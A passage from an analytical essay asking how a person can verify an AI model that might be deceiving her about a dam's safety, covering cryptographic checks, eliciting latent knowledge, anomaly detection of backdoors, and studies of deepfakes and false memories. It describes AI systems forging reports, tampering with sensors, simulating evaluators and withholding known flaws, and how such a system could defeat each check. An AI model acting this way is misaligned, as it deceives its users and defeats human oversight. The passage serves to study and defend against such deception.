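4. The woman tests the signature against the key she believes is his, and it fits.

Cryptographers call this a man-in-the-middle attack, and encryption is also vulnerable to it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method by which two strangers can agree on a secret number even if someone else hears every message they exchange. The method protects against someone who only listens, but an intermediary who can replace messages can agree on one number with the woman and a different one with the engineer.

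A cleverer exchange of messages wouldn't help her establish that she was talking to the real engineer. She shares no secret with him, and everything she knows about him came through the assistant, so she has nothing to check his replies against. The assistant could follow the same steps as he would, using keys it had made up, and she would be just as likely to receive any given series of messages from it as from him. The likelihood ratio of the whole conversation is therefore 1, however good she is at mathematics.

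She could avoid the problem if she had met the engineer beforehand, or if someone she trusted had handed her his key on paper. Ordinary web browsers also rely on trust set up in advance. As heise online explains, the padlock beside a web address means that the site has a certificate, and the browser accepts certificates from a list of issuers that its makers built in. This protects her from an intermediary between her and the site, but not from an assistant that controls the browser.

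Asking about a shared memory doesn't protect the rest of a message. She might ask her cousin what they ate at their grandmother's funeral, which nobody wrote down. The assistant can forward the question to the real cousin, pass on the right answer and change only the sentence about the dam. The secret has to depend on what the message says. For example, the two women could meet and write out a sheet that gives two random three-digit numbers for each day, one meaning "sound" and the other "unsound". The cousin looks at the dam each evening and sends the matching number. If she sends the one for "unsound", the assistant has about one chance in a thousand of guessing the one for "sound". It can still block the number, so they should agree to treat a missing number as a warning. This protects the cousin's verdict as long as the assistant has never seen the sheet, but she can report only what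 is visible from outside.

### Checking a random sample

Sometimes the woman can check a few of the assistant's claims but nowhere near all of them. She can walk to the chemist's or call on a neighbour, and perhaps once a month she can speak to an engineer in person. If 10 per cent of the claims are false and she checks 30 at random, the chance that she finds no false ones is:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042

The assistant therefore escapes detection about 4 per cent of the time. This is true however intelligent the assistant is, as long as it can't predict or influence which claims she checks.

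This is why she must choose the claims after the assistant has committed to its full list. If it knew her 30 choices beforehand, it could tell the truth about those and lie about everything else. If it could change a claim after she had chosen, it could correct the false ones before she reached them. She could prevent both by having it print the list, then rolling dice to choose. If the list is too long to print, she can copy down its hash, so that any later change will show. She should use real dice, because the assistant could pick any "random" number shown on her screen.

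She also needs her own way to find out whether each sampled claim is true. Thirty correct claims about things she can easily check are very little evidence about the water pressure inside the dam, and the same is true of the system's six years of accurate weather forecasts. She has to sample from all the claims, and if the dice roll selects a gauge inside the dam, she has to find someone who can read it.

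Even a perfect sample measures only how often the assistant lies. If it makes 1,000 claims and the only lie is about the dam, 30 random checks have a 3 per cent chance of including it. If a tenth of a very large number of claims are lies, she needs 29 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, and about 3,000 if only a thousandth are lies. An assistant that is honest about everything except the one thing its makers care about will pass most audits. She would do better to use her one conversation with an engineer to ask about the dam.

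### Proofs that a weaker party can check

A person can sometimes check a claim without any other source of information about its subject. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof, in which a weak checker questions a much more powerful prover that may be lying. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson published a well-known example in 1986. It concerns graphs, which are sets of numbered dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the dots of one can turn it into the other.

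Suppose the assistant claims that two graphs with thousands of dots are not isomorphic. If they were, it could prove this by showing the woman the right renumbering. It is much harder to prove that no renumbering works, because there are far too many to try. So she proceeds as follows:

1. She tosses a coin where the assistant can't see it, and picks the first graph for heads and the second for tails.
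2. She renumbers the dots of that graph at random and shows the assistant the result.
3. The assistant has to say which graph she started from.

If the graphs really are different, a powerful enough assistant can always tell. With small graphs, anyone could. If one graph has three dots joined to a central dot and the other has four dots in a row, the assistant only has to look for a dot with three lines. But if the two graphs are isomorphic, every shuffled copy of the first is equally likely to be a shuffled copy of the second. The assistant then has no information about the coin and is right half the time. Its chance of surviving 20 rounds is:

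(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

A cheating assistant would pass all 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. Passing is therefore about a million times more likely if the assistant's claim is true than if it is false, even though every message she received came from the assistant. She needs only a coin hidden from the assistant, a reliable way to shuffle numbers, and her own understanding of why the test works. Adi Shamir showed in 1990 that proofs of this kind cover a very wide range of mathematical questions, including who can force a win in certain board games on very large boards.

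The assistant can't prove in the same way that the dam is sound. The question about graphs depends only on the two graphs, and the woman has both in front of her. If the assistant lies about them, it can't answer, because the information it needs does not exist. The question about the dam concerns a wall that she doesn't have in front of her. The assistant could prove that a wall of a certain shape would withstand certain pressures, and she could check the proof without trusting the assistant, but she would still have to take its word for the dam's actual shape and pressures.

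She might try to imitate the coin toss by choosing a colour at random and asking for a photograph of the dam with a sheet of that colour hanging from it. An assistant that can forge images could supply that photograph whether the wall was dry or wet. The challenge has to be one the assistant can meet only if its claim is true, so asking for another picture doesn't work.

### When the checking tool is compromised

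Apart from the coin toss and the cousin's sheet of numbers, most of these checks need a computer. Ken Thompson explained why this is a problem in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), which describes a program with a secret way in that nobody could find by reading its code.

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into binary code, which the machine runs. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it translated the UNIX login program, it added a second password that only he knew. The login program's source code was unchanged, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the change.

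He then hid the trick in the compiler too. Compilers are usually written in the language they translate, so an old version of the compiler translates each new one. In Thompson's harmless example of the consequence, a programmer who wants to teach a compiler a new symbol first has to write in the source code which number it stands for. Once the compiler has translated that version of itself, the programmer can delete the number from the source code and use the symbol instead, because the binary version now contains the number and will copy it into later versions.

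Thompson did the same with the secret password. He added a second instruction, which told the compiler to insert both tricks whenever it translated a compiler. He translated this version once, installed it and deleted both tricks from the source code. From then on, clean source code produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He also said he could have hidden the trick in a lower layer, such as the instructions built into the hardware, where it would be even harder to find.

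*Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes about the lecture, relays accounts that Thompson carried out the attack inside his organisation. A bug in his version made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. A colleague noticed and rebuilt the compiler from lower-level code, which happened to remove the attack.

A tester can also catch the trick deliberately, using a method David A. Wheeler developed in a 2009 dissertation. She translates the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is clean, the final output should match it bit for bit. Thompson's conclusion is therefore a little too strong, since the tester doesn't have to write everything herself. But she needs a second compiler that doesn't contain the same trick, and a way to compare the two files that doesn't rely on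 the suspect compiler.

The simplest attack on the woman's checks is much cruder than Thompson's. If the assistant runs the program that calculates the hash of last spring's log, it can alter the log and still display the 64 characters that are on her card. If it runs the validator, it can put a green tick beside any photograph. She could instead use an old laptop that has never been connected to the assistant, or have a neighbour do the calculation.

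### What has to be outside the system's control

If the assistant can decide the outcome of every step in a check, it can make the check succeed even when its claim is false. So at least one step must have an outcome the assistant can't decide, such as a coin toss, the numbers on the cousin's sheet, or the output of a separate computer.

The part of a check that lies outside the assistant's control can be very small. A card with 64 characters on it can protect a thousand-page log, even if the assistant still stores the log. But the card protects only the log, and nobody can learn from it whether the inspectors did their work. To check a claim about the dam itself, the woman needs every step between the wall and her to be outside the assistant's control. For example, an engineer she has reason to trust could read a gauge that the assistant can't adjust and sign the reading. She could then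 check the signature on the old laptop, using a key he gave her in person. If the assistant controls any one of these steps, it may be able to change what she concludes.

She doesn't have to be certain that a route is independent. Suppose she has two, each with a one in ten chance of being under the assistant's control and otherwise right 95 per cent of the time. A "sound" verdict from one of them has a ratio of 6.6, as calculated earlier. If controlling one route doesn't make the assistant more likely to control the other, two "sound" verdicts have a ratio of 6.6 × 6.6, or about 43. If it controls either both or neither, the ratio is only 8.9, the same as for two reports from the same assistant. A capable system that had taken over one route would probably try to take over the other, so the true ratio is likely to be between 8.9 and 43.

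Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue that AI systems people rely on for knowledge should be open to being proved wrong. They also want provenance systems and "knowledge sanctuaries" that protect people's resilience. The argument from the intermediary gives a reason to set these up early. While the woman still has an independent channel, she can use it to exchange keys with an engineer or copy down a hash. Once she loses that channel, she would have to do so through the assistant.

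If the system controls everything, every successful check has a likelihood ratio of 1. Even the proof about graphs fails, because an assistant that can see the coin will answer correctly every time, whether or not its claim is true.

She may also be wrong about what is outside the system's control. If the assistant had a camera in the room when she and her cousin wrote out their sheet of numbers, it can send the number for "sound" every evening. She would treat each number as thousand-to-one evidence against forgery, and would be more thoroughly deceived than if she had never made the sheet.

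## Whether the system can be made to report what it knows

The checks described so far all bypass the assistant. But if the assistant forged the inspection report, it may have information about what the report conceals, and the woman's problem would be much easier if someone could make it answer her questions truthfully. She can't do this herself, because doing so requires control over the assistant's training or access to its inner workings. Its makers have both, and they could give an outside inspector access. Researchers call the problem of getting a system to report what it knows eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Latent knowledge means information that a system has and uses but does not reveal in its answers.

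### A diamond in a vault

The Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, named the problem. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery too complicated for the owner to operate. The AI's predictor takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best.

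Most good-looking videos show a diamond because the diamond is there. But some sequences of actions swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond in an empty room, and the resulting videos look just as good. The AI searches for actions that lead to a reassuring picture, so it can arrive at tampering without any wish to deceive the owner. An assistant trained to keep the woman calm could start forging reports in the same way, without being told to.

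Suppose a thief steals the diamond and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond, the AI's predictor has to take account of the screen, and in that sense the AI can be said to know that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues count it as a clear failure if the AI correctly predicts the visible effects of an event but denies that the event happened. They consider only plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, so that a wrong answer can't be blamed on a vague question.

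### Two reporters with the same score

Their first idea is to give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which answers questions in words using what the predictor has worked out. They contrast two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator reports where the predictor represents the diamond as being. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

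The obvious way to train a reporter is to use questions that people can check:

1. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens. If it tampers with the camera, it does so clumsily and they notice.
2. People label each case according to whether the diamond is still there. Suppose they never make a mistake.
3. The direct translator matches every label, because the predictor has the facts right and so do the labels.
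4. The human simulator also matches every label, because it says what people would conclude, and the labels are what people concluded.
5. Training changes a reporter only in response to its errors. Neither reporter makes any, so the scores give no reason to prefer one to the other.
6. A stronger AI then takes over the vault and tampers in a way that nobody could notice. The direct translator says that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator says that it is safe.

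If people do make mistakes in the second step, the human simulator does better than the direct translator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

The same thing could happen to makers who sincerely wanted an honest assistant. Suppose they train it on 500 dams that engineers have taken apart, and it correctly says whether each core was leaking. It would get all 500 right whether it reported the state of the dam or what engineers would conclude, so its perfect score has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two possibilities. In the proof about graphs, the assistant lacked the information it needed to answer if the claim was false, but nothing in this training makes the questions harder for a human simulator than for an honest assistant.

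### Attempts to break the tie

Christiano and colleagues use a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker looks for any possible case where it fails. Several proposals seem promising at first, but the breaker then finds a case where each one fails.

The builder might have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the videos from her own knowledge of what she did. A reporter that imitates the watchers would get some of these cases wrong. But the reporter could instead learn to reason as well as any person could. If people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, it would check the video for signs of all hundred. It would pass training and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody has discovered.

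Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator only has to find a few concepts, such as the diamond's position, in the predictor. The penalty therefore favours the translator as long as the predictor represents the world in roughly human terms. If the predictor tracks the world atom by atom, finding the diamond may be more complicated than imitating a person.

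The builder could also penalise reporters that wait for the finished video, since the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. The breaker replies with a careful robber who first fixes the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is fixed, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, although it is still undecided whether the robber will steal it. A reporter that answers as early as possible could say "safe" at that point.

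The breaker needs only one possible failure to win, however unlikely. So these cases show that the methods aren't guaranteed to work, but one of them might still work most of the time. Christiano and colleagues thought that penalties on computing time, perhaps combined with a check for consistency across many cases, deserved further research.

### Why more sensors do not settle it

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers several versions of a proposal to add a second camera. The owner might install a sensor that the AI has not been told about and show its readings to the people who label the training cases. But a capable AI might notice the sensor, or infer from the owner's past behaviour that there is one. The reporter could then predict the readings of all the sensors and say what a person who saw them all would conclude.

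The owner could instead ask the AI what an imaginary sensor would show, for example one in the far corner of the vault. Every sensor in the AI's training was real. If the AI can tell that this one is imaginary, its training doesn't determine how it will answer.

Some tampering would escape any sensor. In the Center's example, an AI builds an army of tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes. If someone breaks a fake egg to test it, the machines make the sound of a cracking shell and quickly produce a yolk. The Center considers it more realistic that an AI would look for sensors and tamper with each one it found. It is then unclear what would even count as a truthful answer about an imaginary sensor, because the AI would have tampered with that sensor too if it had existed.

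Asking a second AI to design an experiment that exposes tampering has a different weakness, which is that the experiment might itself tamper with the sensors and produce convincing evidence of tampering where there was none. The owner could look at how many steps it takes to produce such evidence, on the theory that real tampering can be exposed in fewer steps than it takes to fake. But if the tampering was thorough, exposing it might take more steps than faking the evidence in an untouched room.

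The Center claims only that these failures are possible. No real assistant is likely to have an army of tiny machines, and the woman below the dam has good reason to want ten neighbours filming the wall. More sensors make deception harder, though how much harder depends on the system's abilities. They do not make the system report what it knows, so she would need to keep adding sensors as it improved.

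### The impossibility theorem of 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are networks of points joined by arrows. Each point stands for a fact about the world, a decision by the AI or a reward the AI receives in training. An arrow from a point to a decision means that the AI has the information at that point when it decides.

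In one of their examples, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody measures sunshine, but it affects all three measurements, so the AI may be able to guess it well. The diagram of this example has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't see sunshine and so can't mark the AI's answers against it. Seepage inside the dam would have the same place in a diagram of the dam case, because it affects the gauges but the people who mark the assistant's answers never observe it directly.

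An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it is the AI's own best guess. More exactly, if the AI is asked about a variable Y, the answer y is honest when, for every other possible value y′:

P(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the AI observes)

These are the probabilities in the AI's own model of the world, which may be wrong. If football linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time, a referee who follows them is honest but untruthful when they are wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an AI that is capable enough and has enough information. Rewarding true answers therefore looks promising as a way to get honest ones.

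Their main theorem concerns what happens when such an AI meets situations unlike those in its training. It assumes the following:

- The AI performs as well as possible, by the standard of the training reward, in every training situation.
- An evaluator rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess.
- The evaluator is always right in training, but would be wrong in at least one situation outside it.
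- The training method is indifferent between AIs that do equally well in training.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an AI that says what the evaluator would conclude instead of giving its own best guess. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, so they earn the same reward. A training method that favours neither goal could therefore produce either kind of AI, and the two would answer differently when the evaluator is wrong. So training only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct.

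A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the AI can learn to predict the mistakes, every AI that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because they have no pattern to learn.

The central idea was already in the 2021 report, but the theorem makes the assumptions explicit. Some of them make the developers' task easier. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. An AI that represents a dam in terms no engineer would recognise would be harder to question.

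### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not give the probability that training goes wrong. Training could produce an honest AI 999 times in a thousand and the theorem would still be true. The woman doesn't need certainty about the dam to decide whether to stay, so a method that usually works would be valuable to her if somebody could show that it usually works. Showing this is difficult because developers can't mark answers to questions they can't check.

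Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, so ordinary training may favour honest reporting if it is the simpler pattern. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to influence which pattern a model learns by telling it, with each training example, how good its evaluator is. After training, they tell the model that its evaluator is ideal and observe how it behaves.

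In one test, a small language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, and its training gave it some reward for agreeing with wrong answers. It accepted 47.9 per cent of the wrong answers with ordinary training and an average of 21.6 per cent with accurate descriptions of the evaluator, but three of the nine training runs showed no real improvement. In the other test, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles. The descriptions raised its rate of even-handed answers from 49.8 to 64.8 per cent, still below the 82 per cent it had scored before it saw any slanted articles. These are small experiments on questions whose answers the researchers knew, so it is unclear whether a model would treat an "ideal evaluator" as someone who knows the truth or merely as a very attentive person.

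The theorem also does not rule out methods that look inside the system. The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training but compute them differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from such methods for future work.

### Reading a hidden word

To test these methods, researchers need a system that is hiding something they already know. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes twenty copies of a language model, each trained to give hints about one secret word but never to write it. Because the researchers know the word, they can check whether an investigator's guess is right.

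The investigator works from the model's activations, the numbers its network produces internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer ordinary questions about these activations, such as what the secret word is. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports a mean score of 0.79 for an activation oracle on this kind of task. A method that looks up similar activations in a stored collection scored 0.73 without any training for the task. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations into recognisable features, scored 0.51.

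So a model can keep a word out of everything it writes, and an outsider can still read that word from its activations most of the time. But this is a single word, and the model is prompted to think about it when the activations are read. An assistant's conclusions about seepage might be spread over many calculations and have no word attached to them.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles that fail because they acquire a blind spot for the concept they are supposed to reveal. Such an oracle would report that the assistant was hiding nothing, and an inspector might believe it. An oracle also learns from examples with known answers, so the problem of the two reporters can recur. It might learn to report either what is in the activations or what an investigator would expect to find there.

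Questioning the model may not reveal what it knows. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built a test model that withholds the software flaws its overseer would probably miss. Their prompts extracted none of these flaws, although the model's private reasoning often named them. They say that methods that examine the model's internals may still work. Hidden knowledge was easier to extract from earlier test models, so a method's success on those was weak evidence that it would work on a system that withholds information more reliably.

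### Detecting an abnormal reason

Another approach tries to detect when the system has reached a familiar conclusion in an unfamiliar way, rather than to read what the system knows. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains this with the vault. Researchers would start with cases where the system predicts that the camera will show a diamond and the diamond really is there. They would find out what inside the predictor normally produces that prediction, perhaps a calculation in which light reflects off an object whose atoms stay in place. When the predictor makes the same prediction again, they would test whether the same explanation applies.

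Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would be an anomaly, because its atoms would not be in place for the usual reason. The inspector can see that the normal explanation has failed without understanding the trick.

The Center has not solved the hard parts of this plan. When it published the proposal, it had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations in a large network would be impossible.

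*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into a test for language models. The vault is a list in a short computer program. Other lines may remove the diamond from the list, and three checks test for its shine, hardness and name. In one case, the program removes the diamond, leaves a rock that is just as hard, and rewrites the other two checks to give the expected results. A model that can predict the checks' results has to tell real diamonds from faked readings, with reliable labels only for simple programs without tampering. Models learned to do this easily when the researchers also gave them the true answers for the hard programs. Without those answers, the best techniques beat simple ones on most of the four datasets but fell short of the maximum.

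Newer results are better, though they come from a different test. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) deals mainly with backdoors, which are hidden rules that someone plants in a network. A backdoor might make the network label any picture with a small checkerboard on it as an aeroplane. The method starts with a few trusted examples that the network handles normally. It makes many small changes to the network's internal settings and records how each one affects the network's performance on the trusted examples and its support for the suspect answer. If the two rise and fall together, the suspect answer probably depends on the same internal mechanisms as the answers to the trusted examples. If they don't, the method flags the answer.

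On image networks, the method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93 across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its probability of correctly ranking a random normal case against a random abnormal one was at least 0.98, where guessing would give 0.5. It worked even when the model's activations had been disguised to defeat other detectors.

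A score of 0.98 could mean, for example, that a detector catches 90 per cent of abnormal cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal ones. Suppose an inspector runs such a detector on the woman's assistant, that it works as well on forged reports as on backdoors, and that the woman starts with a one in ten chance that the assistant is controlling what she reads. If the detector raises no alarm, the likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, and the chance of control falls to about 1.2 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a clean report, calculated earlier for an assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time when honest, would then rise from 6.6 to about 15.6. If the detector raises an alarm, the chance of control rises to about 67 per cent.

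The weakest part of that calculation is the assumption that a detector works as well on forged reports. Keenan and colleagues tested mainly planted backdoors because systems that have become deceptive on their own are hard to obtain, and they describe their evidence on other kinds of anomaly as preliminary. Their theoretical argument also assumes that the abnormal machinery can operate without disturbing normal performance. This assumption fits a backdoor added to a finished network better than it fits an assistant that has learned to use much the same machinery to tell the truth and to reassure people.

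If the assistant was already forging reports when its makers collected the trusted examples, forging is part of its normal behaviour and will not stand out. A report made for an unusual reason can also be correct. For example, if engineers sealed the dam last month with a material the assistant had never encountered, it might correctly report that the dam is sound, but for a new reason.

Finally, the inspector would have to examine the version of the assistant that runs in the woman's house, since its makers could submit an honest version for inspection and install a different one. He would also have to give her the result in person.

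## How complete control can be and whether people notice it

The inspector can give the woman his result in person only because the assistant doesn't control who comes to her door. Every check relies on some gap like this in the system's control, and the sceptic's argument works only if there are almost none. The likely size of the gaps depends on how hard it is to keep a deception going, and they help her only if people notice them.

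### Keeping a false story consistent

True reports about the dam agree with one another because they all describe the same dam, but a forger has to make false reports agree. If the assistant invents an inspection on 4 March, it also has to add an entry for that day to the engineers' log, make the invoice match, and make sure the cousin doesn't mention that the access road was flooded all week.

Any two forged items might contradict each other, and n items form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each pair has a 1 per cent chance of an obvious contradiction, independent of the other pairs. Five items form 10 pairs, and the chance that there are no obvious contradictions is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. Twenty items form 190 pairs, and the chance falls to about 15 per cent.

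A capable assistant could avoid much of this trouble by deriving every forged report from one detailed model of a sound dam. The reports would then agree because they all describe the same dam, as true reports do. But the model doesn't help with evidence the assistant doesn't control. A neighbour who walks her dog along the access road may know that no inspector's van came on 4 March, and the assistant can't change what she saw. The difficulty of maintaining the deception therefore grows mainly with the number of independent channels of information.

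The woman can also look wherever she likes. On her screen this gives her little advantage, because the assistant receives each question before it has to answer. It can make up the inspector's home town when she asks, and then only has to stick to that answer. Outdoors, it may not know whether she will visit the spillway or the pub where the engineers drink, so it would have to prepare both.

Invented witnesses may also fail to persuade someone who can examine what they vouch for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an AI agent that used fake identities during a cyber test to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

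### A false layer inside a headset

In *Inception Attacks* (2024), Yang, Li and colleagues at the University of Chicago took over most of what people saw and heard for a few minutes. They wrote a program that imitates a virtual-reality headset's home screen and apps. The program waits until the user leaves an app, when the scene would change anyway, and then shows the false home screen instead of the real one. Everything the user opens after that is a copy inside the attackers' program, and pressing the exit button only leads back to the false home screen.

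The researchers asked 27 people to try some apps and fill in a form about them, twice. The first form was genuine, but the second was inside the false layer, and all 27 participants typed their university identity numbers into it. Only one participant, who used VR every day, voiced suspicion before the researchers explained the trick, and that person carried on because it was a study.

After the explanation, 14 participants recalled small differences, such as a cursor of the wrong size. All but the one suspicious participant had put these down to ordinary VR glitches. This was reasonable, because regular users had seen plenty of harmless glitches. So a forger only needs to make no more mistakes than honest sources do, whereas the calculation about pairs assumed that it had to avoid every contradiction.

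Only one of the 27 participants was suspicious, but in a study this small the true proportion could plausibly be as high as one in five. The participants knew they were in a university study, where people tend to assume that nobody will harm them. They were wrong only about which program they were using. They knew they were wearing headsets, and they could take them off. The full attack also requires a setting called developer mode, which lets outside programs run commands on the headset. When this setting is off, the home button always leads out of the false layer.

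In a second experiment, 12 people put on headsets and talked to an interviewer in a virtual beach cabin. They heard the interviewer's live voice for two questions and, without being told, recordings of the same voice for two more. Ten suspected nothing. The two who became suspicious were among the four who spoke to the interviewer every day. One had asked for a clarification and got no reply, because the researchers had no recording that fitted. The other found one recording oddly impersonal. A system that could generate the interviewer's speech on demand would have given the clarification, though it might still have sounded impersonal.

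### Telling generated media from real media

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), the largest of the recent experiments on generated voices, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people and compared them with results from 2021. Listeners identified 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as the earlier 72.9 per cent. But they accepted only 64.1 per cent of real recordings as genuine, down from 72.7 per cent.

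Listeners rejected more real speech than in 2021 but didn't catch more fakes, as they would have if they had only become more suspicious. The fakes had therefore probably also become harder to tell from real speech. The likelihood ratio of a listener's verdict that a recording was fake was about 2.7 in 2021 (0.729 / 0.273) and is about 2.0 on the newer figures (0.712 / 0.359).

How well people recognise generated still images depends heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study in which 50,444 people correctly classified 76 per cent of generated photographs and 74 per cent of real ones. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) used 120 pictures selected to be difficult, and 165 people were right only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An assistant could also generate a thousand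 images of a dry wall and show the woman the most convincing one, so the 54 per cent figure is probably the better guide to how she would do. If she were right 54 per cent of the time about both real and generated pictures, her impression that a picture was genuine would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

Practice helps people somewhat in spotting generated images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), seeing a few examples raised people's accuracy on generated images from 42 to 56 per cent and slightly improved their accuracy on real ones. But someone who learns to spot generated faces may not get better at spotting generated voices. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people did better than chance at both, but did not rely on a single general skill.

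The woman knows her cousin's voice, and *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone may be less convincing to people who know the speaker well than to strangers. The evidence is mixed. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants knew the professor whose voice was cloned, but recognised the clone only 37 per cent of the time. A professor's voice is less familiar than a cousin's, though. In the Chicago experiment, the conversation made people suspicious more than the sound did, so the woman might do better to ask her cousin an unexpected question than to listen harder.

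Experiments like these also make people look more carefully for fakes. Researchers told participants in *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) beforehand that some videos were AI-generated. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), viewers could replay each of 36 clips as often as they liked before deciding whether it was real. Someone glancing at a picture of a dam over breakfast has no warning and looks less carefully, so she would probably catch fewer fakes than the participants did.

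### Planting a false memory

Even if the woman saw the wall herself last spring, the assistant may store the photographs she took. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested whether altered pictures change what people remember of the originals. They showed 200 people 24 photographs for two minutes, had them play Pac-Man for two minutes, and then showed them a second set. One group of 50 saw the same photographs again. The other groups saw either a set in which an AI tool had edited half the photographs, or five-second AI-generated videos based on the originals or on the edited versions. One edit added a military vehicle, and another removed signs of melting ice. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs, including 12 about details that the edits changed.

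| What the group saw the second time | Average number of false memories, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The original photographs | 2.3 |
| Videos made from the originals | 2.8 |
| Edited photographs | 3.8 |
| Videos made from edited photographs | 4.6 |

The videos of edited photographs roughly doubled the number of false memories, and people were also more confident in them. The group that saw only the originals made mistakes too, and the altered videos added about 2.4 mistakes per 12 details, or one in five. This happened even though the second set was labelled "AI-enhanced". The researchers tested people within minutes, so some of them may have mixed up the two sets without losing their memory of the first. The pictures also had nothing to do with the participants' own lives.

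Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe earlier experiments on more personal memories. In one, half the participants formed complete or partial false memories after seeing a fake childhood photograph and doing guided imagery exercises over three interviews. In a separate experiment, a social robot gave people wrong information in conversation before a memory test, and 77 per cent of the false words it supplied appeared as errors in their memories.

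An assistant with years of access to someone's photographs might well be able to change a particular memory, such as one of a damp patch on a wall. This is far less than what happens in Kraft's scenario, in which captors falsify every factual memory a person has. Even the people who saw the videos of edited photographs remembered more details correctly than incorrectly.

### Gaps that people leave unused

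A channel outside the system's control helps only those who use it. In an experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing, Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing China's internet censorship. Nearly half of that group never used the tools, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

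Some students also received four months of encouragement, first through newsletters about foreign websites and then through news quizzes with small cash rewards. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford University, reports that their reading of the *New York Times* in Chinese rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading foreign news after the rewards ended, and by the end of the experiment about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students were paying for access themselves. They had also learned about events the censors had hidden, and had become more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy.

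Chen and Yang doubt that fear had kept the students off the blocked sites, since a few newsletters and small prizes were enough to change their habits. They think the students had underestimated the value of what was there. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). The students' roommates also learned a little. If a student knew about a censored event, her roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly.

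Milgrom's ideal buyer assumes the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, but Chen and Yang found that students who knew about the censorship still couldn't fully correct for it. The woman has one advantage over the students, because she already has a particular question and a strong reason to want it answered. But if the reassuring pictures on her screen stop her from asking it, the assistant can keep her from finding the answer without controlling the road to the dam.

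### An inspection along a fixed route

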